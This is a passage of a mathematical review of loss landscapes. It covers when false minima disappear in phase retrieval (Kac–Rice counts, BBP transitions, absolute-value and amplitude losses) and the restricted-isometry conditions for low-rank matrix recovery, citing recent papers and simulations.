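At other overlaps, the landscape becomes simple at smaller α. At q = 0.4, the complexity of all critical points, including saddles with many descent directions, turns negative at α ≈ 4.55. Maillard and colleagues find that the number of minima, counted regardless of their loss, always decreases as q increases from zero, so those at the equator are the last to disappear.

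These results have the level of rigour usual in theoretical physics. The reduction to a few scalar unknowns is unproved, and so is the uniqueness of the solution, although the numerical search for minima never found a second one. The calculation becomes unreliable as q approaches 1, so it gives little information about the region very close to the signal.

### Why 7.49 is an upper bound

Even if every step of the calculation is correct, the last minima may disappear at a lower ratio than 7.49, for two reasons.

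The condition on the signal direction is necessary for a minimum but not sufficient. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) has curvature 1 along each axis but curvature −1 along the diagonal (1, −1). Similarly, the Hessian can have positive curvature in the signal's direction and still have a negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector points only partly towards the signal. The count up to 7.49 includes such saddles. Maillard and colleagues find that an instability of this type, a BBP transition, removes all the minima at the equator at a lower ratio.

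The calculation also gives the annealed complexity, which can be positive even if a typical dataset has no such minima. Maillard and colleagues expect the quenched complexity, which they have not calculated, to lower the threshold further.

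## Phase retrieval: when gradient descent starts to succeed

Gradient descent can start to succeed before all the false minima disappear, because the BBP transition turns the minima it meets into saddles. For the smooth loss with a = 0.01, gradient descent from a random start already succeeds in simulations at a sample ratio of about 4. Counting the minima gives an upper bound of 7.49 on the ratio where the last false minimum disappears.

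### One strong direction in a random matrix

Take a symmetric d × d matrix W of independent Gaussian numbers, scaled so that for large d its eigenvalues follow a semicircular density between −2 and 2. Adding 2 to every eigenvalue moves the spectrum to the interval from 0 to 4. The result resembles the Hessian at a marginal minimum, which is a minimum whose smallest curvatures are close to zero. Now lower the curvature by s along a single direction v, a vector of length 1 that has nothing to do with W:

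H = W + 2I − s vvᵀ.

To see whether H has a negative eigenvalue λ, write the equation Hu = λu as (W + 2I − λI)u = s(v·u)v, solve it for u and take the product with v. This leaves

1 = s · vᵀ(W + 2I − λI)⁻¹v.

Because v is unrelated to the eigenvectors of W, the factor after s is the average of 1/(x − λ) over the eigenvalues x of W + 2I. For λ ≤ 0 this average is largest at λ = 0, where it equals 1. A negative solution therefore exists only if s is greater than 1. It is

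λ = −(s − 1)²/s,

and its eigenvector has an overlap of √(1 − 1/s²) with v.

| s | Lowest eigenvalue of H | Overlap of its eigenvector with v | Curvature along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | −0.17 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.33 | 0.94 | −1 |

Below s = 1, the random part hides the special direction v, so the lowest eigenvector is no closer to v than a random vector would be. At s = 1, an eigenvalue leaves the bulk. This is the BBP transition, which Baik, Ben Arous and Péché described in 2005 for sample covariance matrices.

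When s is between 1 and 2, the curvature along v is positive, but H has negative curvature in a direction that combines v with directions where W + 2I is almost flat. The count that gives 7.49 still includes saddles of this kind.

### How a minimum becomes a saddle

In phase retrieval, the signal plays the part of v. With u = θ·x and w = θ₀·x as before, the Hessian on the sphere is, up to a constant shift, the average of ℓ″(u, w) xxᵀ over the samples. For the loss (u² − w²)²/(a + w²),

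ℓ″ = (12u² − 4w²)/(a + w²),

which is negative when |w| is more than √3 times |u|. A sample with a large |w| has a feature vector with a large component along the signal, so the negative terms lower the curvature mainly in that direction. With more samples, the other eigenvalues spread less and the signal's effect stands out more, which corresponds to a larger s.

For points at the equator (q = 0), the transition occurs at the α for which some g > 0 satisfies both

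1 = α E[r²] and 1 = α E[(1 − w²) r], with r = gℓ″/(α + gℓ″).

The equation with r² locates the lower edge of the bulk, and the other sets the signal's eigenvalue equal to that edge. The averages are over the joint distribution of u and w at a given point in the landscape, so the threshold depends on the point.

*Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks* (Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to the quartic loss on a sphere. It started from a conjecture in the physics of disordered systems that gradient descent first drops to the most numerous minima. These minima, called threshold states, have a fairly high loss and are marginal, meaning that the bulk of their Hessian eigenvalues extends down to zero. Any eigenvalue that separates below the bulk is therefore negative, and the minimum becomes a saddle with a descent direction partly towards the signal.

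Training on labels that carried no information about the signal gave the loss of these states. With true labels and d = 16,384, the loss fell to the same level and paused. At α = 6 it stayed there, at α = 12 some runs escaped, and at α = 18 and 24 it dropped rapidly to zero. In a run with d = 2,048 and α = 10, the lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian separated from the others just as the loss reached this level.

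To predict the threshold, they approximated the distribution of u and w at the marginal minima with non-rigorous methods from statistical physics, and got α ≈ 13.8. But many of their runs succeeded at much lower ratios, generally once α reached about 7, and they could not explain the discrepancy. The number of runs ranged from 500 at d = 8,192 to 125,000 at d = 32.

### An early instability that fades

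Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota (2024), in *From Zero to Hero*, traced the discrepancy to the start of the descent. They replaced the quartic loss with the one given above, setting a = 1. At a random start, u and w are independent Gaussians, and the BBP transition occurs at α = 1.13. Above this ratio, the Hessian at almost every random point has a direction of descent that is correlated with the signal. At the marginal minima, the transition occurs only at about α = 6.55 using the distribution of u and w from simulations, or at 6.9 using the distribution from the statistical physics approximation.

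When α is between 1.13 and 6.55, a useful direction exists at the start but disappears during the descent. At α ≈ 5.05, for example, it is gone at time 3, where each step advances time by the step size. The formula for ℓ″ suggests why. Gradient descent makes |u| similar to |w| on most samples even if θ remains perpendicular to the signal. When the two are equal, ℓ″ is 8w²/(a + w²), which is positive, so samples with a large |w| no longer lower the curvature along the signal.

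Whether gradient descent can use the direction in time depends on d. While the instability lasts, the overlap grows from its initial value of about 1/√d roughly as

q(t) ≈ e^(ct)/√d,

where c depends on the curvature. Reaching a fixed overlap therefore takes a time proportional to log d. As d tends to infinity this time exceeds any fixed limit, the direction disappears first, and gradient descent ends in a marginal minimum unless α is above 6.55.

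But log d grows slowly. To reach an overlap of 0.4, gradient descent has to multiply its initial overlap by about 9 when d = 512 and by about 400 when d is a million. At the same growth rate, the larger problem takes only 2.7 times as long, although it has about 2,000 times as many parameters. So even very large simulations can succeed well below the ratio that applies as d goes to infinity.

In a run by Bonnaire and colleagues with d = 2,048 and α = 3.1, the loss fell quickly and then stayed on a plateau for most of the run. Meanwhile, the overlap with the signal grew to about 0.4 in absolute value, where the Hessian still had a descent direction towards the signal. The run eventually recovered the signal up to its sign. Gradient descent from random starts with d = 512, 1,024 and 2,048 also succeeded at α well below 6.55.

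### Which minima become unstable first

The 2024 calculation treats the marginal minima as a single group, but Maillard and colleagues distinguish them by loss. For each loss value, they take the distribution of u and w that their Kac–Rice calculation predicts for minima at the equator and insert it into the BBP condition.

For a = 0.01, the minima with the highest loss become unstable first, at α ≈ 2.76, and those with the lowest loss last, at α ≈ 4.39. Typical minima, which are the most numerous, become unstable at α close to 4. For a = 1, the threshold for typical minima is 5.94.

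| Sample ratio α (a = 0.01) | Minima at the equator | Gradient descent from a random start, for very large d |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.76 | stable at every loss | ends in a false minimum |
| 2.76 to about 4 | those with the highest loss are now saddles | ends in a false minimum |
| About 4 to 4.39 | only those with lower loss remain | succeeds |
| 4.39 to 7.49 | all have become saddles, which the count still includes | succeeds |
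| Above 7.49 | the count itself predicts none | succeeds |

The last column assumes that typical minima are the ones that stop gradient descent. That would follow if minima attracted equally many starting points regardless of their loss, but nobody has shown that they do.

The simulations support the assumption. When gradient descent failed, its average final loss was close to the value predicted for typical minima, at overlaps of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The end points also had the predicted Hessian eigenvalues and joint distribution of u and w in tests at α = 3.5 and 4.5. This distribution is far from Gaussian, so the agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence.

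### Simulations without the early escape

To test a prediction for infinite d in simulations, where d is finite, one has to prevent gradient descent from using the early instability. Bonnaire and colleagues did this by removing the component of θ along the signal after each of the first 60,000 steps, which kept the overlap at zero while the loss fell to its plateau. They then continued with ordinary gradient descent. The procedure requires knowing the signal, so it is only a diagnostic tool.

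With a = 1, the success rates for different d then changed at about the same ratio, α ≈ 5.5. This was still below their predicted 6.55, and they suspected further finite-size effects. According to Maillard and colleagues, the finite-size analysis in the published version, *The role of the time-dependent Hessian in high-dimensional optimization* (2025), gives a transition at about 5.55 for a = 1 and about 4.0 for a = 0.01.

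Maillard and colleagues extended the method to starts that already contain information about the signal. They used d = 512 and a = 0.01, and held the overlap with the signal at a chosen value q₀ for the first 60,000 steps. Gradient descent then ran freely for up to 108,000 steps. They made 1,000 to 2,400 runs for each combination of α and q₀, each with a new dataset and start. A run counted as a success if its final overlap exceeded 0.99 in absolute value.

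For q₀ = 0, the success rate crossed one half near the predicted threshold for typical minima. The agreement is weaker for a = 1, where the transition at d = 512 was gradual and fell between 4.15 and 5.20, below the predicted 5.94. The finite-size analysis gives 5.55, which is closer to the prediction.

As q₀ increased, gradient descent from informed starts began to succeed at much smaller ratios than the calculation predicts. Part of the mismatch arises because failed runs end in minima with an overlap higher than q₀. When Maillard and colleagues compared the success rate with the prediction for the average final overlap of the failed runs, the gap shrank but did not close. They suggest that finite-size effects, which are harder to control at high overlaps, also contribute, and that the annealed complexity probably makes the predicted thresholds too high.

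### Extra parameters

Adding parameters to the model also changes the curvature at a random start. In *Overparametrization bends the landscape*, Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota (2025) study models whose output is the average of several squared projections. The signal has p* vectors and the model has p, so phase retrieval is the case p = p* = 1. They use the same kind of normalised loss and calculate when the Hessian at a random start gains an eigenvector correlated with the signal.

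Increasing p usually lowers this threshold, but in a few cases raises it slightly. As p grows without limit, the threshold can fall as low as p*/2. For phase retrieval this is 0.5, the ratio below which no method can do better than guessing when d is large. A model with many vectors in effect averages the Hessian over many random guesses, which reduces the randomness from any single guess.

Extra vectors can also change the type of transition. In the usual BBP transition, as in the matrix example, the eigenvector's overlap with the signal rises continuously from zero. With enough extra vectors, the overlap jumps from zero to a positive value. This happens when the density of eigenvalues falls to zero exponentially at its lower edge. In finite problems, the eigenvector then carries information about the signal at ratios well below the calculated threshold.

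These thresholds apply only to the start of the descent. Annesi and colleagues expect extra parameters to help gradient descent through the early instability in problems of practical size, but they do not calculate when the minima further down become unstable.

### What efficient algorithms reach when false minima remain

Gradient descent may still find a useful fit at ratios too low for it to recover the signal. Montanari and Zhou (2026), in *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization*, study which training and test errors polynomial-time algorithms can reach at these ratios. In their setting, the features are Gaussian and the labels depend on a few projections of the features. This setting includes two-layer networks with a fixed number of units.

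The trivialization threshold is defined here by the best points in the landscape. Above the threshold, the global minimum is unique, is correlated with the signal and has a strongly convex neighbourhood, and efficient algorithms can find it. Below it, either all nearly optimal points are almost perpendicular to the signal, or an informative global minimum exists but efficient algorithms cannot find it or it lacks a strongly convex neighbourhood.

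Montanari and Zhou construct a two-stage version of approximate message passing and prove which training and test errors it reaches as n and d grow. They expect that no polynomial-time algorithm can do better. For related models in physics, algorithms whose output changes smoothly with the data provably cannot pass a similar limit, but Montanari and Zhou do not prove this for their own setting.

In the numerical example, each label is a multiple of max(w, 0) plus noise. The model is not given this function and uses u + √2(u² − 1) instead. Training maximises the correlation between the model's output and the labels. The example takes the limit where the number of samples per parameter grows and the signal in each label weakens in proportion. In this limit, the problem becomes equivalent to a version of the hidden tensor problem.

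In this example, simulated gradient descent closely matched the theoretical training and test errors of the two-stage algorithm. Both had a much higher test error than Bayes-optimal message passing, which uses the true relation between features and labels. Gradient descent already performs about as well as Montanari and Zhou expect any efficient algorithm to perform on this risk, so the gap does not show that it optimised badly. Unlike message passing, the risk assumes the wrong relation.

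### Why a trivial landscape is sufficient but not necessary

On a trivial landscape, gradient descent succeeds whichever path it takes. From a random start, it also succeeds if the minima on its usual path are unstable, even if there are other minima elsewhere.

For the loss with a = 0.01, comparing 4.0 with 7.49 overstates the evidence that false minima remain when gradient descent starts to succeed. Maillard and colleagues calculate that all the minima they follow at the equator are unstable from 4.39 on. Gradient descent would then succeed despite false minima only between about 4.0 and 4.39, a range that is narrow compared with the uncertainty of the simulations. The range could be wider, because the calculation describes the most numerous minima at each loss, and rarer, more stable ones may remain above 4.39.

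The experiments with a = 1 give clearer evidence. Ordinary random starts succeeded at ratios where runs of the same size, first held at the equator, still ended in false minima, so the minima existed and the ordinary runs avoided them. Theoretical work on the problem that combines a noisy matrix with a noisy tensor also supports this. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues point out that gradient descent succeeds there with high probability in a range where exponentially many false minima provably exist.

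A better starting point further widens the range of α where gradient descent succeeds. Bonnaire and colleagues started from the lowest eigenvector of the Hessian at a random point, which can be computed from the data alone. With a = 1, these runs fully recovered the signal once α reached about 2.14. For α between 1.13 and 2.14, they ended in minima that partially overlap with the signal, so false minima also exist away from the equator.

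## Phase retrieval with an absolute-value loss: false minima that more samples do not remove

The guarantees for phase retrieval so far use smooth losses and exact labels. In imaging, some labels are wrong because of sensor failures and recording errors, according to *A DC Composite Optimization via Variable Smoothing for Robust Phase Retrieval* (2026). As in least squares, a few bad labels can dominate the fit under the quartic loss. Duchi and Ruan (2017), in *Solving (most) of a set of quadratic equalities*, minimise the average absolute error instead:

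Rₙ(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ |(θ·x_i)² − (θ₀·x_i)²|.

With the absolute-value loss, a sample's gradient depends on the sign of its error but not the size, much as a median ignores how far away an outlier is. The drawback is that the risk has corners. With one parameter and a signal of 1, the risk is a multiple of |θ² − 1|, which has corners at its two minima. With d parameters, sample i produces a corner wherever θ·x_i = ±θ₀·x_i.

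### The population risk

Averaging over Gaussian features smooths out the corners everywhere except at θ₀ and −θ₀. Take a signal of length 1, and let t be the component of θ along it and r the length of the rest. Then

R(θ) = (2/π) [2r + s·arctan(s/(2r))], with s = t² + r² − 1.

Davis, Drusvyatskiy and Paquette (2017), in *The nonsmooth landscape of phase retrieval*, found the critical points of R. Wang and colleagues calculated the curvatures.

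| Critical points of R | Value of R | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 1 | −2 in all directions |
| θ perpendicular to θ₀, with length 0.4416 | 0.94 | −1.57 along the signal, 1.57 along θ, 0 in all other directions |
| θ = θ₀ and θ = −θ₀ | 0 | undefined: R has a corner and rises at least 2/π times as fast as the distance |

As with the quartic loss, the population landscape has a sphere of saddles perpendicular to the signal, and it is trivial because every critical point other than ±θ₀ has a direction of descent.

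### How noise turns a maximum into a minimum

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function of one variable,

Hₙ(t) = −t² + a|t|,

where a is the average of n independent standard Gaussian numbers. The expected value of a is zero, so the population version is −t², which has a maximum at t = 0. For finite n, a is positive half the time. The term a|t| then rises in proportion to the distance from zero, while −t² falls only with its square. Close enough to zero the rise wins, and t = 0 is a local minimum.

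More data make this minimum narrower and shallower, but it exists with probability one half for every n. Its rim lies at t = ±a/2, a²/4 above the bottom. For n = 100, a typical positive a is about 0.1, which puts the rim at ±0.05 and makes the minimum 0.0025 deep. For n = 10,000, the rim is at ±0.005 and the depth is 0.000025.

In the circle example at the start, the ripple's slope and curvature both shrank as n grew. But at a corner, the slope jumps from −a to a, and no finite negative curvature can cancel even a small jump.

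### Three results about the empirical risk

At a corner, the gradient does not exist, and a set of subgradients replaces it. For |t| at zero, this set contains every slope from −1 to 1. A point is critical if its set of subgradients contains zero. The nonsmooth counterpart of a strict saddle is an active strict saddle. One example is the origin for the function |x| − y², which rises sharply on both sides of the line x = 0 and curves downwards along it. In general, an active strict saddle lies on a smooth surface. Along the surface, the function is smooth and has a direction of negative curvature. Away from the surface, the slopes do not tend to zero. Several subgradient methods with small random perturbations are known to avoid such points.

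Wang and colleagues first show that the saddles of Rₙ are harmless. If n is at least 2d, then with probability 1 every critical point of Rₙ is either a strict local minimum or an active strict saddle. The surface at a critical point consists of the points where θ·x_i has the same value as at the critical point for every sample with zero error. At most d samples can have zero error at a point other than ±θ₀. If exactly d samples have zero error at a critical point, the surface is a single point and the critical point is a sharp minimum, from which the risk rises linearly in every direction.

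The second result is that for every fixed d of at least 4, the expected number of sharp spurious minima grows at least in proportion to n^(d/2 − 1). For d = 10, doubling the number of samples multiplies this lower bound by 16. The exponent comes from counting candidates. Pick d samples and a sign s_i for each, and solve the d linear equations

θ·x_i = s_i (θ₀·x_i).

They have one solution, at which all d samples have zero error. If all signs agree, the solution is θ₀ or −θ₀. To get a lower bound, Wang and colleagues count only solutions with exactly two minus signs that lie within about 1/√n of the sphere of saddles. For fixed d, the expected number is a product of three factors:

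- The number of ways to pick d samples is of order n^d.
- The probability that a solution lies close enough to the sphere is of order 1/n, because both its component along the signal and its remaining length must fall within about 1/√n of a given value.
- The probability that the solution is a minimum is of order n^(−d/2). The other n − d samples exert a total pull that is random and of order √n in each direction. The d chosen samples have V-shaped losses, which can hold θ in place only against a pull of bounded size, so the random pull must happen to be small in all d directions at once.

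A larger n makes each candidate less likely to be a minimum, but the number of candidates grows faster.

An average can be large because of a few rare datasets, as with the annealed complexity. The third result excludes this explanation. If N is the number of minima counted, the Paley–Zygmund inequality states that

P(N > 0) ≥ (E[N])² / E[N²].

For example, if one dataset in five had M minima and the others had none, the right-hand side would be 1/5 for any M. Wang and colleagues calculate both averages with a version of the Kac–Rice formula and find that the ratio tends to a limit above 0.136 for every d of at least 4, so the probability of a spurious minimum stays above 0.136 as n grows. They had conjectured years earlier that such minima exist, and found the proof in 2026 with the help of ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, which proposed counting only the minima near the sphere of saddles.

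The true probability is probably higher, since the proof counts only some of the minima. For d = 4, Wang and colleagues generated 100 datasets for each of six values of n from 12 to 64 and tested every candidate, about 8.9 million per dataset at n = 64. At every n, more than half of the datasets had a spurious minimum, and the share changed little with n.

### The step of the uniform convergence argument that fails

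The argument for smooth losses needs both the gradients and the Hessians of Rₙ to be close to those of R. The first condition still holds for subgradients. Ruan (2024), in *Subgradient Selection Convergence Implies Uniform Subdifferential Set Convergence*, proves that the sets of subgradients of Rₙ and R differ by at most about √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. The critical points of Rₙ therefore approach those of R as n grows. In the one-dimensional example, the slopes of Hₙ and −t² likewise never differ by more than |a|.

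The second part fails. Away from the corners, the Hessian of Rₙ exists and equals the average of 2x_i x_iᵀ over samples with |θ·x_i| > |θ₀·x_i|, minus the same sum over the other samples, both divided by n. As n grows, this matrix converges, but not to the Hessian of R. At a point on the sphere of saddles, the limits are:

| Direction | Curvature of R | Curvature of Rₙ between corners, for large n |
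|---|---|---|
| Along the signal | −1.57 | −1.88 |
| Along θ | 1.57 | 0 |
| All others | 0 | −0.94 |

The corners cause this difference. The risk bends upward abruptly at each corner. Taking the expectation spreads these bends into ordinary positive curvature, but in a finite sample they stay concentrated at the corners. Where d corners meet, the upward bend outweighs any negative curvature in every direction, so Rₙ can have a sharp minimum next to a population saddle. A proof that controls only subgradients cannot rule this out because the slopes involved are very small.

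### What the counterexample covers

For each fixed d, the probability of a trivial landscape ends up at or below 0.864 as n grows. This rules out a guarantee for all n ≥ Cd like the one for the smooth quotient losses. Adding a logarithmic factor or a higher power of d to the sample requirement would not help, because the guarantee would still have to hold for all larger n.

The theorem is less informative about the proportional regime, because its proof fixes d and lets n tend to infinity without determining how large n must be compared with d. It therefore does not establish that false minima exist at α = 10 for large d, although it would be odd if they were absent there and appeared with more data. The theorem also assumes exact labels and real Gaussian features, so it does not cover the outliers that motivate the loss.

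Corners in the loss do not always produce false minima. Wang and colleagues cite proofs that the sum of absolute errors has no false minima when fitting a symmetric rank-one matrix, but they conjecture that other low-rank recovery problems with corners behave like phase retrieval.

The minima in the proof are useless as estimates because they lie close to the sphere of saddles and have almost no overlap with the signal. But they are easy to detect, because the absolute-value training loss is about 0.94 at these minima when the signal has length 1, and zero at the signal.

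No false minimum can be close to the signal. Davis and colleagues derive this from two properties of Rₙ. It rises at least in proportion to the distance from ±θ₀, and it becomes convex when a multiple of ‖θ‖² is added. With the constants for Gaussian features and large α, every other critical point is at least about 0.64 from ±θ₀.

### Whether algorithms get stuck

Wang and colleagues tested recovery with d = 100 and ratios α from 2 to 12, using 100 datasets for each ratio. Each run started at a random point on the sphere of saddles, shifted by between 0.008 and 2 in a random direction, and took up to 500,000 steps of a subgradient method with small random perturbations. The recovery rate rose sharply near α = 4 and hardly depended on the size of the shift, so starting next to the region where the false minima gather did not prevent recovery.

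The experiment does not show that the method avoided false minima at these ratios, because testing every candidate is impossible for d = 100 and the number of false minima is unknown. The method may have succeeded because the minima are so narrow. One sample's corner has a slope of order 1/n, while the negative curvature along the signal does not shrink with n. By a rough estimate, each false minimum is therefore about 1/n wide in that direction, or a few thousandths for n = 400, and a method with longer steps can jump over it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the theory of active strict saddles cannot by itself explain why these methods succeed, since avoiding saddles is not enough when there are false minima.

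Older guarantees avoid the question of false minima by covering only methods that start near the signal. One can compute such a starting point from the data, for example from the leading eigenvector of a suitably weighted covariance matrix. From there, the subgradient method of Davis and colleagues shrinks the distance to the signal by a constant factor at each step. Duchi and Ruan replace each square inside the absolute value by its linear approximation at the current guess, solve the resulting convex problem and repeat. Their method converges faster, and about five repetitions are enough in practice. It also tolerates arbitrary errors in a constant fraction of the labels. In simulations with at least 1,000 parameters and exact labels, it recovered the signal in 80–90% of cases at α = 2.

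### Rounding off the corners

Zheng and Xue (2024), in *Smoothed Robust Phase Retrieval*, replace the absolute error |e| with a smooth function such as √(e² + δ²), which differs from |e| mainly when |e| is smaller than δ. They prove that for any fixed δ below some constant, the risk has no spurious minimum with high probability if n is at least a constant times d log d. With exact labels, the global minima are still θ₀ and −θ₀, because each term is smallest when its error is zero.

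The constant in front of d log d depends on δ, and less smoothing requires more samples. In the one-dimensional example, replacing |t| with √(t² + δ²) makes the curvature at zero a/δ − 2, so zero can be a false minimum only if a exceeds 2δ. For δ = 0.1, this happens with probability 2.3% at n = 100 and 0.003% at n = 400. For δ = 0.01, the probability is 42% at n = 100 and falls to 2.3% only at n = 10,000. As δ tends to zero, the required number of samples grows without limit, which agrees with the result for the unsmoothed loss.

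Smoothing the loss keeps most of its robustness to corrupted labels. If a small fraction p of the labels is arbitrary and the rest are exact, all local minima lie within a distance of order δp/(1 − p) of θ₀ or −θ₀. Zheng and Xue then minimise the original risk starting from the minimum they find, which recovers the signal exactly.

### The amplitude loss

A different loss with corners compares amplitudes instead of their squares:

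Rₙ(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ (|θ·x_i| − |θ₀·x_i|)².

This loss has a corner where θ·x_i = 0. Expanding the square gives a term −2|θ₀·x_i||θ·x_i|, so the corner points upwards, while the corners of the absolute-value loss point downwards. A local minimum cannot sit on an upward-pointing corner, so the mechanism of the counterexample does not apply.

*Phase retrieval via overparametrized nonconvex optimization* (McRae, 2025) proves that adding parameters can remove the false minima of this loss. The unknown becomes a matrix X with d rows and p columns, and the length of the vector Xᵀx_i replaces |θ·x_i|. If n is at least a constant times d and p is at least another constant, then with high probability every local minimum satisfies XXᵀ = θ₀θ₀ᵀ when the labels are exact. With noisy labels, the estimation error is at most proportional to the size of the noise. The features need not be Gaussian. For the quartic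 loss, McRae used on the order of log d columns.

At every local minimum, the error in the fitted amplitudes is at most the bound for a global minimum plus an extra term. For real numbers, this term is proportional to 1/(p − 1), where p is the number of columns. With enough columns, the term is too small to allow a false minimum. With a single column, p − 1 is zero, so the inequality gives no bound.

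McRae also gives a version that is smooth for p ≥ 2 and has the same guarantee. Each sample gets its own unknown unit vector, which plays the role of the missing sign. Ordinary least squares gives the best X for any choice of these vectors, so only the vectors remain to be optimized.

The smoothed amplitude losses, such as the two in *The global landscape of phase retrieval I* (2021), do not need the extra columns. No one yet knows whether the original amplitude loss with one column has false minima.

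## Low-rank matrix recovery: samples, measurement quality and extra parameters

Phase retrieval is a special case of low-rank matrix recovery, because the label (θ₀·x)² is a weighted sum of the entries of the rank-one matrix θ₀θ₀ᵀ. In the general problem, the signal is a d₁ × d₂ matrix M* of rank r*, so it is a sum of r* matrices of the form uvᵀ. For example, if each film rating is the dot product of r* numbers describing the person's taste and r* numbers describing the film, the table of all ratings has rank at most r*.

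Each of the n measurements is a weighted sum of the entries of M*, with known weights. One fits a product UVᵀ, where U and V have r columns each, by minimising

f(U, V) = ½ ‖A(UVᵀ) − A(M*)‖².

Here A(E) is the list of n measurements of a matrix E, scaled so that its squared length equals that of E on average, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and r = 5, the factors U and V have 10,000 parameters in total, while the full matrix has a million entries. The risk is not convex in U and V. Changing the sign of both factors gives another solution, but the average of the two solutions is zero, which is not a solution unless the target matrix is zero.

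If the weights are independent Gaussian numbers, the population risk is ½‖UVᵀ − M*‖², the same as if every entry were observed. Its landscape is trivial because, at any critical point that is not a global minimum, the fit lacks some component of M*, and rotating a column towards that component lowers the risk. The next step is again to show that this property survives small changes such as partial observation. *Nonnegative Low-rank Matrix Recovery Can Have Spurious Local Minima* (2025) calls this a stability argument.

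### Restricted isometry

For low-rank problems, the usual measure of such a change is the restricted isometry constant δ. At rank k, it is the smallest number for which

(1 − δ)‖E‖² ≤ ‖A(E)‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖E‖²

holds for every matrix E of rank at most k. With unlimited Gaussian data δ is zero, and for δ < 1 no non-zero matrix of rank k or less is invisible to the measurements. The rank that matters is k = r + r*, the highest rank that the error UVᵀ − M* can have. Gaussian measurements reach a given δ with high probability if n is at least a constant times δ⁻²k(d₁ + d₂), so halving δ takes four times as many samples. The ratio κ = (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) carries the same information and does not depend on how one scales the measurements.

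### The sharp condition

McRae and Zhang (2026), in *Sharp recovery and landscape guarantees for the nonconvex matrix LASSO*, prove that with exact measurements every critical point without a direction of negative curvature satisfies UVᵀ = M* if, at rank r + r*,

δ < 1/(1 + √(r*/r)), or equivalently κ < 1 + 2√(r/r*).

The limit on δ is 1/2 for r = r* and 2/3 for r = 4r*. Earlier proofs needed much better measurements. *No Spurious Local Minima in Nonconvex Low Rank Problems* (Ge, Jin and Zheng, 2017) assumed δ = 1/20, which by the δ⁻² rule takes 100 times as many samples as δ = 1/2. It also added a penalty to keep U and V balanced in size, which the new proof does not need.

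A simplified version of the argument shows where the ratio r/r* comes from. Let M = UVᵀ be a critical point without a direction of negative curvature, and suppose its rows and columns are perpendicular to those of M*. Write σ for the size of the weakest of its r components and S for the sum of the sizes of the components of M* (its nuclear norm). The fit can move towards M* by rotating its weakest column. Since this does not lower the risk, the gain from adding the missing signal is at most (1 + δ)σS. By restricted isometry, the same gain is at least (1 − δ)‖M − M*‖². The squared error ‖M − M*‖² is at least rσ² + S²/r*, which is at least 2σS√(r/r*). If κ = (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) is less than 2√(r/r*), the two bounds on the gain contradict each other, so no such point exists. A finer version of the argument covers all other critical points and gives the full condition κ < 1 + 2√(r/r*).

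Extra columns therefore help because a fit with many wrong components has at least one weak component, which it can give up cheaply.

### A false minimum with complete data

McRae and Zhang show that the limit is tight by constructing measurements that produce a false minimum as soon as κ exceeds it. The smallest case has 2 × 2 matrices and r = r* = 1. The signal M* has a 1 in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. Let G be the diagonal matrix with entries 1/√2 and −1/√2, and choose measurements with

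‖A(E)‖² = ‖E‖² − (1 − 1/κ)⟨G, E⟩²,

where ⟨G, E⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. These measurements are weak only in the direction of G. Four of them are enough, and they determine all four entries of any matrix, so one could find M* by solving linear equations.

Now take a fit that has the number m in the bottom-right corner and zeros elsewhere. Its risk is

½ [1 + m² − ½(1 − 1/κ)(1 + m)²],

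which is lowest at m = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) = δ. A wrong entry in the bottom-right corner lowers the risk because, together with the missing top-left entry, it forms an error in the direction that the measurements hardly register.

A rank-one fit has to rotate to reach the signal from there. Suppose U and V both acquire a small top-left component t. Their product then gains t² in the top-left corner, which lowers the risk by (1 − δ)t², and t√δ in each off-diagonal corner, which raises the risk by δt². The net change is (2δ − 1)t², so the point is a saddle for δ < 1/2 and a false minimum for δ > 1/2. For κ = 4, δ is 0.6 and the false minimum has a risk of 0.2, compared with zero at the signal.

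Repeating these four measurements a million times increases n but leaves δ unchanged, so the false minimum remains.

With r columns and r* = 1, the wrong fit has r components of size δ/√r. Rotating one of them still reduces the loss by (1 − δ)t², but the offsetting increase is only δt²/√r. The wrong fit remains a local minimum only if δ/√r exceeds 1 − δ, which is the theorem's condition δ > 1/(1 + 1/√r).

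### How many Gaussian samples the condition needs

The sample ratio for a model with exactly r* columns is α = n/[r*(d₁ + d₂)], where n is the number of samples. For Gaussian measurements, one can find upper and lower bounds on the α at which McRae and Zhang's condition starts to hold.

Gordon's inequality for Gaussian matrices implies that the ratio ‖A(E)‖/‖E‖ lies roughly between 1 − t and 1 + t for all matrices E of rank k at once, where t = √(k/n)(√d₁ + √d₂). This bounds κ above by ((1 + t)/(1 − t))².

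A lower limit comes from looking only at matrices whose columns lie in one fixed k-dimensional space. They have kd₂ free numbers, so the problem is an ordinary regression with n samples and kd₂ parameters. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, κ is then at least ((1 + s)/(1 − s))² with s = √(kd₂/n). For large square matrices of low rank, the two calculations give:

| Columns r | Limit on κ | Condition fails for α below | Condition holds for α above |
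|---|---|---|---|
| r* | 3 | 14 | 56 |
| 2r* | 3.83 | 14 | 57 |
| 4r* | 5 | 17 | 69 |
| 9r* | 7 | 25 | 98 |

With Gaussian measurements, a constant number of samples per parameter thus makes the landscape trivial, without a factor of log d. But the constant is large: for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 5, 56 samples per parameter comes to about 560,000 measurements, more than half the number of entries.

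The condition is sharp because no weaker limit on δ works for all possible measurements, but it does not give the trivialization threshold for Gaussian ones. Restricted isometry depends on the worst matrix of rank r + r*, whereas a false minimum requires errors to line up with the signal, as in the 2 × 2 example, which is much less likely in random data. In simulations by McRae and Zhang at α = 2.35, the landscape with r = r* appeared benign, although the second calculation gives κ ≥ 23 at that α.

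By this criterion, extra columns do not reduce the number of Gaussian samples needed either. They raise the limit on κ, but the measurements must then preserve the lengths of higher-rank matrices.

### When extra columns create false minima

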